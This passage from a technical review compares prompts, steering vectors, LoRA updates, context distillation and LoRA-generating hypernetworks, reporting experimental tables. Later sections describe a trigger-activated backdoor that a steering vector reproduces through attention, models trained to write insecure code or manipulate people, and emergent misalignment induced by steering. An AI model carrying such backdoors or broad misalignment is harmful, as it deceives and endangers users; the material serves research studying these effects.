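Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive another kind of limit, based on what a model learns in pretraining. Suppose each training sequence comes from one of many sources, and the model has to predict the next token without being told the source. The best possible predictor is Bayesian. It starts with a prior probability for each source, updates these probabilities as it reads, and averages the sources' predictions, weighted by the updated probabilities. A prompt gives this predictor evidence before the real sequence begins.

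For example, suppose every training sequence comes from a coin with its own probability of heads, and these probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the Bayesian predictor gives the next head a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A prompt can make this predictor behave as if the probability of heads were known to be 20%. After a prompt of 50 flips with 10 heads, it predicts heads with probability 11/52, or about 0.21. After 500 flips with 100 heads, it predicts about 0.201. Longer prompts with the same proportion of heads bring the prediction arbitrarily close to 0.2 and make it less responsive to later flips.

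Now suppose the target is a mixture in which half of the sequences come from a coin with a 20% chance of heads and half from a coin with an 80% chance. The best predictor initially gives heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, the probability that the sequence comes from the 80% coin is 0.8, so the predicted probability of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

No prompt of coin flips can make the predictor start at 0.5 and move to 0.68 after one more head. To start at 0.5, the prompt must contain equally many heads and tails, say k of each. After one more head, the prediction is (k + 2)/(2k + 3), which is highest for an empty prompt, at 2/3. Longer balanced prompts lower it further, to 3/5 for k = 1 and 4/7 for k = 2, because they are stronger evidence that the coin is fair.

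More generally, updating the uniform prior on any sequence of flips gives a distribution over coins with a single peak, whereas the target has two. After n flips, the variance of that distribution is at most 1/(4n), so it narrows to a point as the prompt grows. The predictor fails even though both coins are well within the pretraining range, because no sequence of flips can narrow the possibilities to exactly those two.

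Genewein and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer and on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They pretrained both on sequences of 100 flips from random coins, then adapted them to sequences of 50 flips from each target.

| Method | Single 20% coin | Mixture of 20% and 80% coins |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all six-flip prompts | Not optimal | Not optimal |
| Soft prompt of six vectors | Optimal | Better than no prompt, but not optimal |
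| Full fine-tuning | Near-optimal or optimal | Optimal |
| LoRA, rank 4, transformer only | Near-optimal or optimal | Optimal |

A soft prompt of 25 vectors did not reach the optimum for the mixture either. This result is only experimental, because the Bayesian proof covers prompts made of coin flips, not soft vectors. A soft prompt brought even an untrained transformer close to optimal predictions for the mixture, although its performance fell rapidly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning.

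The proof also depends on the prior. If pretraining had used only two coins, with a one-third and a two-thirds chance of heads, a balanced prompt would leave both equally likely. Genewein and colleagues construct other predictors that read the prompt as a program specifying the desired mixture. The result does not apply directly to language models, because a model that can follow the sentence "the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time" may be closer to these predictors than to the coin predictor.

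### The rank that LoRA needs

LoRA's limits come from matrix rank. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, begin with a purely linear network, which multiplies its input by L square matrices in turn. The target is a single matrix, and E is the difference between the target and the product of the original matrices. If each matrix gets an update of rank R, the updates can change the product by a matrix of rank at most RL. The smallest possible error, measured by the largest singular value of what remains, is therefore

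σ_{RL+1}(E)

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of E from largest to smallest. Suppose they are 5, 3, 1 and 0.5. With one layer and a rank-1 update, the error is at least 3. With two layers it is 1, and with two layers and rank 2 it is zero. An exact match requires R to be at least rank(E)/L, rounded up. Zeng and Lee assume that the original matrices, and certain combinations of them with parts of E, are invertible, which is true of random matrices with probability 1.

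The result extends to networks with ReLU when the biases are trained too. Large biases keep most of the ReLUs switched on for every input in a bounded range, so groups of layers act as linear networks. If the original network has M layers for each layer of the target, and both have width D, a rank of D/M is enough. For example, a 32-layer network of width 4,096 can match any one-layer target with rank-128 updates. To match a 32-layer target, this construction may need rank 4,096, which is full rank.

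LoRA can turn one transformer into any other of the same size using updates whose rank is half the width. Half is enough because matrices such as W_Q and W_K act in pairs, and each can supply half of the required change. The proof leaves out skip connections and again assumes that the biases are trained. An update of that rank has as many parameters as the square matrix it changes, so the theorem does not show that LoRA can do this with fewer trained parameters than full fine-tuning.

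Only the linear result proves that a lower rank must fail. For the nonlinear networks, the threshold ranks are sufficient, and training sometimes found better low-rank updates than the ones the proof constructs. In tests with networks of width 16, the error was close to zero at the predicted rank of 8 and above. Pretraining on the target distribution reduced the required rank, as the theory predicts when E has a lower rank.

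Zeng and Lee also prove that small updates spread through a network can match a target that large changes to only some layers cannot. If the first layer of a random ReLU network stays frozen, then with probability 1, no change to the later layers can make the network match a given one-layer target exactly.

Practical tasks rarely require turning one network into an arbitrary other one, so much lower ranks can be enough. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) estimates a rank threshold for each task and tests it on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with three language-understanding datasets. LoRA settled at a higher training loss when its rank was below the estimate, while ranks at or above it all reached almost the same loss, close to that of full fine-tuning. Matching training loss is a weaker standard than the exact equality in Zeng and Lee's theorems.

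### The results by assumption

In the table, "fixed" means the result applies to any model that meets the assumptions, and "chosen" means the proof constructs the model.

| Intervention | Result | Main assumptions | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Cannot change relative attention among the original tokens | One layer, same inputs to that layer | Fixed | Petrov and colleagues |
| Steering vector | Cannot reverse opposite preferences of two queries | Same vector at every token, one attention layer, no normalisation | Fixed | Attention formula |
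| Soft prompt | Cannot fit some pairs of examples at any length | One layer, full-rank attention matrices, enough dimensions | Fixed | Wang, Chauhan and colleagues |
| Soft prompt | Can approximate every function in a broad class | Bounded inputs, limited rate of change | Chosen | Wang, Chauhan and colleagues |
| Hard prompt | Deciding whether a good one exists is NP-complete | Polynomial length, worst case | Chosen | Yu and colleagues |
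| Hard prompt | Cannot solve every task | Polynomial length, answers of unlimited length | Fixed | Yu and colleagues |
| Hard prompt | Short ones barely change average loss; long ones obscure the query | Sufficiently extreme lengths; for long prompts, queries with equal length and last token | Fixed | Yu and colleagues |
| Hard prompt | Cannot turn a random-coin predictor into a two-coin predictor | Ideal Bayesian predictor, uniform prior | Fixed | Genewein and colleagues |
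| LoRA | Cannot match a linear target below rank(E)/L | Linear network, invertible matrices | Fixed | Zeng and Lee |
| LoRA | Can match any transformer of equal size at half the width | No skip connections, trained biases, invertible matrices | Fixed | Zeng and Lee |

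## Experiments that turn a prompt into a fixed vector or weight update

The exact rank-1 patch changes with every token, so deleting a prompt while keeping its effect requires a reusable patch that approximates many token-specific ones. Only experiments can show how well it approximates them for a given prompt.

Before anyone had proved the theorem, researchers knew that one vector can sometimes replace a prompt. Dherin and colleagues describe two precursors from 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson found that a transformer condenses the examples in a prompt into a "task vector", an activation that encodes the rule behind them. Adding this vector to the activations for a new input produced similar outputs without the examples. Todd and colleagues built "function vectors" from the outputs of particular attention heads, which they identified by intervening on heads and measuring the effect. These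 vectors could make the model perform a task even in unfamiliar contexts.

### Fitting one patch to many queries

Dherin and colleagues' reusable version is the "thought patch". They choose K calibration queries. For query k, let aₖ be the attention output without the prompt and δₖ the context vector, so that the exact patch maps aₖ to Wδₖ. The thought patch is the single matrix M that minimises

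Σₖ |Maₖ − Wδₖ|²

This is ordinary linear regression, with the aₖ as inputs and the Wδₖ as targets.

A low error on the calibration queries is weak evidence that the patch has captured the prompt. If the aₖ are linearly independent, some matrix maps each one exactly to its target, even if the targets are random. In a model of width 4,096, a matrix can fit up to 4,096 queries this way. Testing the patch requires measuring its error on other queries.

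In the small example used earlier, every query needed the correction (2, 1), and a patch that was exact for a = (1, 0) and a = (0, 1) added twice that at a = (1, 1). Fitting all three queries gives

M = [[4/3, 4/3], [2/3, 2/3]]

This adds two thirds of the correction for the first two queries and four thirds for the third. More calibration data spreads the error out but can't remove it, because the correction is not a linear function of a.

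To test the thought patch, Dherin and colleagues again used a one-layer transformer trained on regression problems. They fitted patches to between 1 and 100 calibration queries and tested each patch on 100 others. With few calibration queries, the patch overfitted. With more, the gap between calibration and held-out error narrowed, and the patched model's outputs approached those of the prompted model on both sets. The test was favourable because the inputs had only two dimensions and the correct answer was a linear function of the query.

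### From a toy model to Gemma

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, extended the method to a language model, Gemma 3 1B. They run the model twice on the same question and answer, once with the instruction and the original weights, and once without the instruction and with the weights patched so far. Working up from the first layer, they record the difference δᵢ between the two attention outputs at each token i and compute two updates:

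- The thought vector is the average of the δᵢ, and acts as a bias at the end of the block.
- The thought matrix is (Σᵢ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹, the solution to the regression above.

Because Gemma has a gated MLP and no biases, the method fits separate matrices for W_g and W_u and uses a third regression to build the thought vector into W_d.

Mazzawi and colleagues use the first formula to justify making steering vectors by averaging activation differences. The justification is weak, because the average is the best constant approximation to any set of vectors, including sets that no constant describes well. They also say the second formula explains low-rank model editing because it is a sum of rank-1 terms, but a sum of many such terms can have full rank. The inverse in this formula exists only if the aᵢ span the model's whole width. A few short examples contain too few tokens for that, so many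 different matrices fit them equally well.

The table compares the original model with the instruction to the patched model without it.

| Task | Examples used for the patch | With prompt | Patched, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrite toxic sentences: remaining toxicity | 10 | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Rewrite toxic sentences: similarity to reference | 10 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
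| Translate French words: similarity score | 10 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words: similarity score | 10 | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Match countries and capitals | 5 | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The perfect arithmetic scores come from test sets of only 20 problems and are the best results over ten training steps. On the toxic sentences, the patch removed as much toxicity as the prompt did, but its rewrites were further from the reference versions.

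The result for capitals is the most surprising. The prompt contained no facts about geography, only an instruction to name the capital, and the model answered 79% of the questions with it. The patch therefore failed to bring out knowledge already in the weights. Five examples may have been too few, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

Mazzawi and colleagues also tried to store new facts, using dictionaries of invented keys and values. With the question wordings used to fit the patch, accuracy was 100% for four entries and 91% for 32. With new wordings, such as "what value corresponds to key" in place of "the value of", it fell to 83.3% for four entries and 42.7% for 32. Much of what the patch stored evidently depended on how the question was worded. None of these tests measured the patch's effect on unrelated requests, although the weight change stays active for those too.

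### Learning where a prompt acts

In *Steer Like the LLM* (ICML 2026), Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte measured how a prompt's effect varies from token to token. They had a model write an answer under a prompt, ran the same answer through the model without the prompt, and took the difference in activations at each token. For sycophancy, the difference was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. This may partly explain why Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering keeps much of steering's effect while acting on very few tokens.

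A constant vector could reproduce a prompt's effect at one layer if all these differences pointed in the same direction and had the same length. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps the first assumption and drops the second. To the activation h at each token, it adds

α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, w and b are trained to estimate how strongly the prompt would act at that token, and α is the overall strength, which the user sets. PSR is therefore an activation adapter with a single output direction.

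PSR was trained either to reproduce the prompted model's activations or to make the prompted answers more probable. For the persona and instruction tests, the training data excluded most answers in which the prompt had failed or the text was incoherent. PSR can therefore score higher than the prompt by imitating mainly the answers in which the prompt worked.

The persona test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. A language model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The scores below are for answers as coherent as the prompted model's. All methods except the averaged vector were trained to match the prompted activations.

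| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength from token to token at a single layer added 9 to 25 points. Steering at every layer helped more, and constant vectors then did about as well as PSR. For personas, a single vector seems to fall short of a prompt mainly because it acts at only one layer.

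The activations support the same conclusion. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama 3.2 3B towards sycophancy with a constant vector at one layer, the activations at that layer were further from the prompted ones than with no steering. Later layers partly corrected this. With constant vectors at every layer, the activations ended up fairly close to the prompted ones, perhaps because later layers move the effect to the right tokens. PSR at every layer came closer still. From layer 10 onwards, it matched the prompted activations better than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

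Instructions about format were harder to imitate. Across four models, the prompt produced the required format in 62 to 86% of cases, PSR at every layer in 61 to 72%, and constant vectors at every layer in 37 to 69%. A constant vector at one layer produced it in only 11 to 19%, barely above the 7 to 12% for a model with no instruction. The strength was fixed at α = 1 in this test, so the constant vectors might have done better with tuning.

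These PSR scores come from training on the prompted answers. Training PSR to reproduce the prompted activations usually gave lower scores, and for several types of instruction the error in the activations hardly fell. A single direction per layer evidently couldn't copy what the prompt did inside the model, even where it could produce the right format. Some instructions also contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write, and one vector for "write in sections" can't distinguish two sections from three. When such instructions were excluded, PSR at every layer beat the prompt on three of the four models.

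The published summary of *Steer Like the LLM* describes the method as suited to single instructions and not yet to full system prompts.

### Context distillation

Engineers can also convert a prompt by ordinary training. In context distillation, a teacher model reads the prompt c and a student model does not. The student is usually a copy of the teacher. Training adjusts the student to minimise

KL( p_teacher(y | x, c) ‖ p_student(y | x) )

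averaged over many queries x and answers y. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are the same. The student has to match the teacher's outputs, but its activations can be quite different.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, used a variant in which the student writes the answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on them, so it learns from the kinds of text it will produce itself. The variant also swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence, which pushes the student towards the teacher's most likely answers. They distilled two system prompts of about a paragraph each, one for medical multiple-choice questions and one for classifying harmful statements.

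| Prompt and model | No prompt | Prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
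| Safety, Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The distilled models scored higher than the prompted model every time. A faithful copy would have scored the same, so distillation did more than copy the prompt. The distilled models had trained on questions from the same datasets as the test, and Ye and colleagues reported the average accuracy of the three checkpoints that scored highest on the test, which inflates the scores.

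The same pattern held for notes a model had written about its own earlier attempts at a task. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the model solved 9.4% of the levels unaided, 48.4% with the notes in its prompt and 53.9% after on-policy distillation.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, put the original prompt back after distillation. This lowered accuracy in eight of 14 combinations of task and model, and often turned correct answers into wrong ones, though one might expect the prompt to make no difference if the weights had fully absorbed it. Training had shaped only the student's answers without the prompt, so nothing constrained its answers when the prompt was present. Adding a penalty for differences between the student's answers with and without the prompt reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 cases.

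This result shows that a weight update can match a prompt on one class of inputs and behave badly just outside it. It doesn't show that distillation failed on prompt-free inputs, because if the update has the same effect as the prompt, a model with both gets that effect twice and may overshoot.

### Networks that write LoRA updates

Ordinary distillation needs a new training run for every prompt. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, can avoid this. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained one on about 3.2 million texts to read a document and produce a rank-8 LoRA update for Gemma 2 2B. The updated model then answers questions about the document without seeing it. Text-to-LoRA, an earlier hypernetwork from some of the same researchers, produced updates from task descriptions but could not store document contents effectively.

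In the table, a score of 1 means the model did as well as it did when reading the document. The distillation columns also use rank-8 LoRA updates. For one column, training used the test question itself, and for the other it used questions that another model generated about the document.

| Test | Generated LoRA | Distilled on the test question | Distilled on 25 to 100 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
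| SQuAD (short passages) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (long texts) | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| MultiFieldQA (long texts) | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| QASPER (research papers) | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The middle column is an experimental version of a pointwise match. A rank-8 update can nearly always store what the model needs to answer one known question. Scores fall when one update has to serve questions not known in advance. On MultiFieldQA and QASPER, the update lost about half the benefit of reading the document. Even with the document in view, the model's answers on the long texts scored only 0.34 to 0.39 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answers.

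The length of a text matters less than how much information the update must store from it. In another test, the model had to recall a four-digit number stated in one sentence of a long text. The generated updates worked almost perfectly for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the generator for this test had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. But the question was always the same, so the update had to store only four digits.

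The generator's main advantage is speed. It took about 0.2 seconds per long document, compared with about 40 seconds for distillation on the test question and around seven minutes for distillation on 25 generated questions. It also needed as little as 4 to 5 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 46 to 60 for distillation on the generated questions. These figures exclude training the generator, which must be done once for each base model. Raising the rank to 16 increased the score on the full SQuAD test from 0.81 to 0.90.

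A more worrying failure occurred when the text was unrelated to the question. Charakorn and colleagues had the generator convert the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked SQuAD questions without their passages. The model scored 0.10, compared with 0.20 when the same sentence was in its prompt. Ordinary distillation did not cause this drop. They suspect that the generator learned to treat every question as being about the converted text, since that was always true in training.

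The method in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates the updates for all layers together so that they can be coordinated. It answers questions about documents better than earlier generators, but not as well as a model that reads the document.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that directly trained updates for different documents are nearly orthogonal, while generated updates are much more alike and concentrated in fewer directions. If all generated updates share a component, it would act regardless of what the text contained, which might help explain the damage to answers on unrelated questions.

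Researchers are now applying the approach to instructions as well as documents. *Parametric Skills* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that turns a written description of a skill into a LoRA update. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's comments.

### Which prompts convert well

Persona prompts convert best into a fixed vector or weight update, followed by prompts for single tasks, such as adding numbers or classifying statements, and format instructions whose details don't change. These prompts call for a similar change in behaviour whatever the user asks, so one fixed update can serve most queries. A prompt full of facts is harder to convert because each question needs a different part of it. A fixed update can still hold a small set of facts, but it may work only for questions with familiar wording.

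The type of prompt does not always predict the result, as the instruction to name capitals shows. The methods also differ too much for a clear ranking. The persona results come from steering vectors fitted to hundreds of prompted answers, the capitals result comes from a patch fitted to five examples, and most of the document results come from a generator for a 2-billion-parameter model.

There is little evidence for Charakorn and colleagues' claim that safety and alignment prompts are "prime candidates" for conversion. Ye and colleagues' safety prompt concerned a single yes-or-no judgement, whereas a deployed system prompt may contain dozens of rules, some of which apply only in rare situations. Distillation can match a prompt only on the kinds of queries used in training, so a developer who deleted the prompt after distilling it would need to test the rare cases separately.

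## Experiments that replace a trained update with a steering vector

Some researchers test whether a steering vector can replace a trained change to the weights. They fine-tune a model, add a vector to the base model, and measure how much of the change in behaviour the vector reproduces. If the base model scores 1% on a test, the fine-tuned model 76% and the base model with the vector 70%, the vector recovers (70 − 1)/(76 − 1), or 92%, of the gain.

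Researchers can compute the vector from the fine-tuned model, for example by averaging the differences between its activations and the base model's. If this vector works in place of the update, the update was probably doing something close to adding a constant. Researchers can instead train a new vector on the task itself. If that vector works, a constant shift is enough for the task, but the update may have worked quite differently.

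Both are stricter tests than the adapters that Adila and colleagues placed after each block, because those adapters' shifts vary with the activation.

### Out-of-context reasoning

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* used both kinds of vector. In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws a conclusion that its fine-tuning examples never state. For instance, the team trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then asked it to identify City 12345. In another task, the model learned to choose risky options and then had to describe its attitude to risk; in another, it learned the outputs of an unnamed function and had to say what the function did.

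The team trained a rank-64 LoRA update on one MLP layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the update mostly used one of the 64 directions available to it.

This does not quite show that the update adds a constant. An update that added 5b at one token and −b at another would also pass the test, because the absolute value of cosine similarity does not depend on length or sign. Such an update has a single direction but a variable strength, like a rank-1 LoRA update. This may help explain why the constant vectors the team extracted were less reliable than the update itself.

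Newly trained vectors did at least as well as LoRA on these three tasks. For the cities and functions, however, the experimenters added the vector only at the tokens of the codename. The vector was constant, but they chose when it applied, whereas the input has to determine when a weight update takes effect.

Vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds also often had low cosine similarity to each other. They were also very different from the obvious candidate, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its codename. If many different vectors can work, finding one that does is weak evidence of which direction the LoRA update used.

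The team trained a backdoor into the model, so that it chose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option otherwise. Adding a constant vector at the last token of every prompt gave almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. This was the most surprising result, because the same vector was added whether or not the trigger was present.

The vector probably works through attention. It can change the last token's query so that this token attends strongly to the trigger whenever the trigger is present. The trigger's value can then push the model towards the risky option. The backdoor stopped working when the team replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those of the base model, which supports this explanation.

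The task was originally meant to test whether the model could report that it had a backdoor. It could not after either LoRA or steering, and both versions scored below the unmodified model. So the vector reproduced the trained behaviour, but LoRA had produced no out-of-context reasoning for it to reproduce.

### Models that describe their own behaviour

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this work to two more tasks. In one, they trained a model to write insecure code and then asked it how secure its code was. In the other, they trained a model to manipulate a person into saying a target word, such as "ring", without using the word, and then asked it what the word was.

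The experiment used a rank-1 LoRA update on the last MLP matrix of a single layer. The main direction of change over 20 tokens was extracted from this update, and a separate vector was trained from scratch. The table gives the proportion of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
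| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 update | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Adding a constant amount of the direction worked nearly as well as adding an amount that varied with the input. This result is more informative than the change having a single direction, which using rank 1 guaranteed. In the word game, the rank-32 update scored higher than either vector, so the simpler interventions missed some of its effect.

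Some of the test questions are easy to answer without self-knowledge. One asks, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and requires a single word, so a vector that only made the word "risk" more likely would be enough to pass. Such a vector is a less convincing explanation for correct answers to questions that ask for a numerical rating or for a film title containing the target word.

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness has a separate representation in each domain, partly because the vectors for risky choices and insecure code had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. This is weak evidence on its own, because two vectors for the same function can also be dissimilar. Their transfer test is better evidence, because the model described its behaviour correctly in only 10 to 22% of answers when they used the vectors from one domain in the other.

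### Mathematical reasoning

Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors for mathematics by reinforcement learning on the task, so the vectors' success shows only that constant shifts are enough. They also trained rank-4 LoRA updates. The table gives the difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points, for models trained and tested on the same kind of problem.

| Model | School problems, vectors | School problems, LoRA | Competition problems, vectors | Competition problems, LoRA |
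|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −5.1 | −2.4 | +6.9 | +9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | −6.6 | −1.1 | −5.2 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.1 | −2.3 | −5.3 | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.0 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −2.0 |

In five of the eight comparisons, the vectors scored at least five points below full fine-tuning. LoRA closed between 43% and 84% of the gap in these five cases, although Sinii and colleagues write that it always closes the remaining gap. It closed the gap completely when the base Llama model was trained on competition problems and tested on school problems, where LoRA scored 0.4 points above full fine-tuning.

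They attribute LoRA's advantage to its finer control over what it adds to the residual stream. That is plausible, but a rank-4 update to the weight matrices also has many more parameters than one vector per layer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from responding to the input rather than from having more parameters to train.

Full fine-tuning was not always a strong baseline either. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, both smaller interventions beat it by a wide margin on competition problems. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters prevented overfitting. Poorly chosen settings for full fine-tuning could also explain the gap, and the team acknowledges trying only a narrow range.

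### Image and video generators

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) ran a more carefully controlled experiment on a different kind of transformer, the diffusion transformer, which turns random noise into an image or video over a series of steps. At each step, the model predicts a velocity, which determines how the current noisy image changes. Developers often use reinforcement learning to make such models draw legible text, combine objects correctly or produce images that people prefer.

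For each of eight publicly available models that others had trained in this way, the team added steering vectors to the blocks of the original model. The vectors differed between layers and between early and late steps. They also differed between image and text tokens if the model handled these separately, and between the runs with and without the prompt if the model did both. Otherwise the vectors were the same for every prompt and token. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium they contained 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA update from reinforcement learning.

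The team fitted the vectors to make the steered model's velocity match the fine-tuned model's, without using the reward. These are a third kind of vector, trained to imitate a particular fine-tuned model rather than to do the task. They recovered 90.0 to 96.3% of the reward gain in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models.

The table compares several methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, by the share of the gain that each recovered.

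| Method | Human preference score | Legible text | Object composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged activation differences | 61.0% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Fitted vectors | 90.8% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Fitted LoRA with as many parameters | 90.8% | 97.0% | 93.4% |
| Original LoRA update cut to rank 1 | 43.1% | 62.8% | Not reported |
| Vectors trained by reinforcement learning | 103.6% | 104.6% | Not reported |

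Averaging missed most of the gain for text and composition. Poor scaling doesn't explain the failure on text, because the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the averaged ones produced 96% of the full fitted vectors' gain. If the team had only tried averaging, it would have wrongly concluded that no constant shift could teach the model to write legibly.

The eight-model study compared the fitted vectors with a LoRA of equal size, which the work on mathematics did not do. The LoRA's shifts could depend on the input, but it showed no clear advantage over the vectors in any of the study's comparisons after reinforcement learning. On one video model it was much worse, at 69.7% compared with 111.9% for the vectors.

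Cutting the original update to rank 1 recovered much less of the gain. This doesn't rule out a low-rank update producing the gain, because the fitted LoRA on the image models had a rank of only 2 and did as well as the vectors. Cutting an update to rank 1 discards all but one of its components without retraining the one that remains.

The original update did more than add a constant. When Meral and colleagues averaged the changes that the LoRA update made and added only that average, they closed 62.5% of the squared difference in velocity between the original and trained models for human preference, but only 30.8% for text. The fitted vectors closed only 68.9% of the difference for text yet recovered 94.4% of the reward gain, so much of what reinforcement learning changed was evidently unnecessary for the reward.

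To check whether vectors could imitate any small change to the weights, the team also replaced the trained updates with random ones that changed the model's output by a comparable amount. Fitted vectors reduced the difference in velocity by 86.5% and 68.8% for the trained updates, but by only 44.0% and 32.6% for the random ones. Changes from reinforcement learning are therefore easier to imitate with a constant shift than random changes are.

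The vectors and the updates also seem to work in similar ways. Training on human preferences made the model's images duller and less varied, and the fitted vectors reproduced both side effects almost exactly. For a given prompt, the variety of images fell to 51.7% of the original level in the trained model and 52.2% in the steered one.

Both the vectors and the trained update depend heavily on changing what the image tokens read from the text. In one test, the image tokens instead read the keys and values that the text tokens would have had without the intervention. This left 20.5% of the vectors' gain for legible text and 26.4% of the trained model's. This dependence also explains how one shift can help the model write different words for each prompt, since the prompt supplies the words and the vector only changes how the model uses them.

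The vectors did worse when fine-tuning had taught the model something new. In one experiment, supervised fine-tuning taught a generator the faces of six fictional people from ten images of each. Vectors recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered 81 to 91%. With a painted cat toy, the vectors captured its general appearance but missed details of its face.

This contrast fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards things it can already do. But the two kinds of training also used different methods and data, so the novelty of the faces may not be the only cause of the contrast. Meral and colleagues don't claim that the trained models need these vectors to reach their scores, or that the updates from reinforcement learning are low-rank.

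### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2025 work by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, who produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They found that a single rank-1 LoRA update was enough to cause it.

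Adding one direction can therefore produce broad misalignment, but that result doesn't show whether the amount added has to vary with the input. Cao and colleagues tested adding a constant amount.

They fine-tuned six models on insecure code with LoRA, then ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on 6,000 coding requests and averaged the differences in activations. They added the resulting vectors to a few layers of the base model while it read the prompt and generated the first few tokens. They then measured the share of harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

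On one set of 313 requests, this share was 0% for the base version of Qwen 3.5 27B, 19.8% after fine-tuning and 23.3% with steering. Steering produced a higher share than fine-tuning in all six models, and the gap was sometimes large. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the share was 21.7% after fine-tuning and 57.5% with steering. Control vectors made from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase.

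A steering vector can exceed the fine-tuned model's effect without reproducing it. The team multiplied the average difference by 3 before adding it. In a separate test of different strengths on Qwen 3.5 27B, the unmultiplied vector produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests. The share rose to 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where nearly all the answers were incoherent. On the 313 requests, fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share of harmful answers from 2.2% to 0.6%, but using the vector instead raised it to 20.5%.

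Cao and colleagues test their vectors with direct requests for harmful help, which adds to the doubt. They note that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. The vectors may mainly weaken the model's tendency to refuse, so the results don't establish that a constant vector reproduces the broader change in character.

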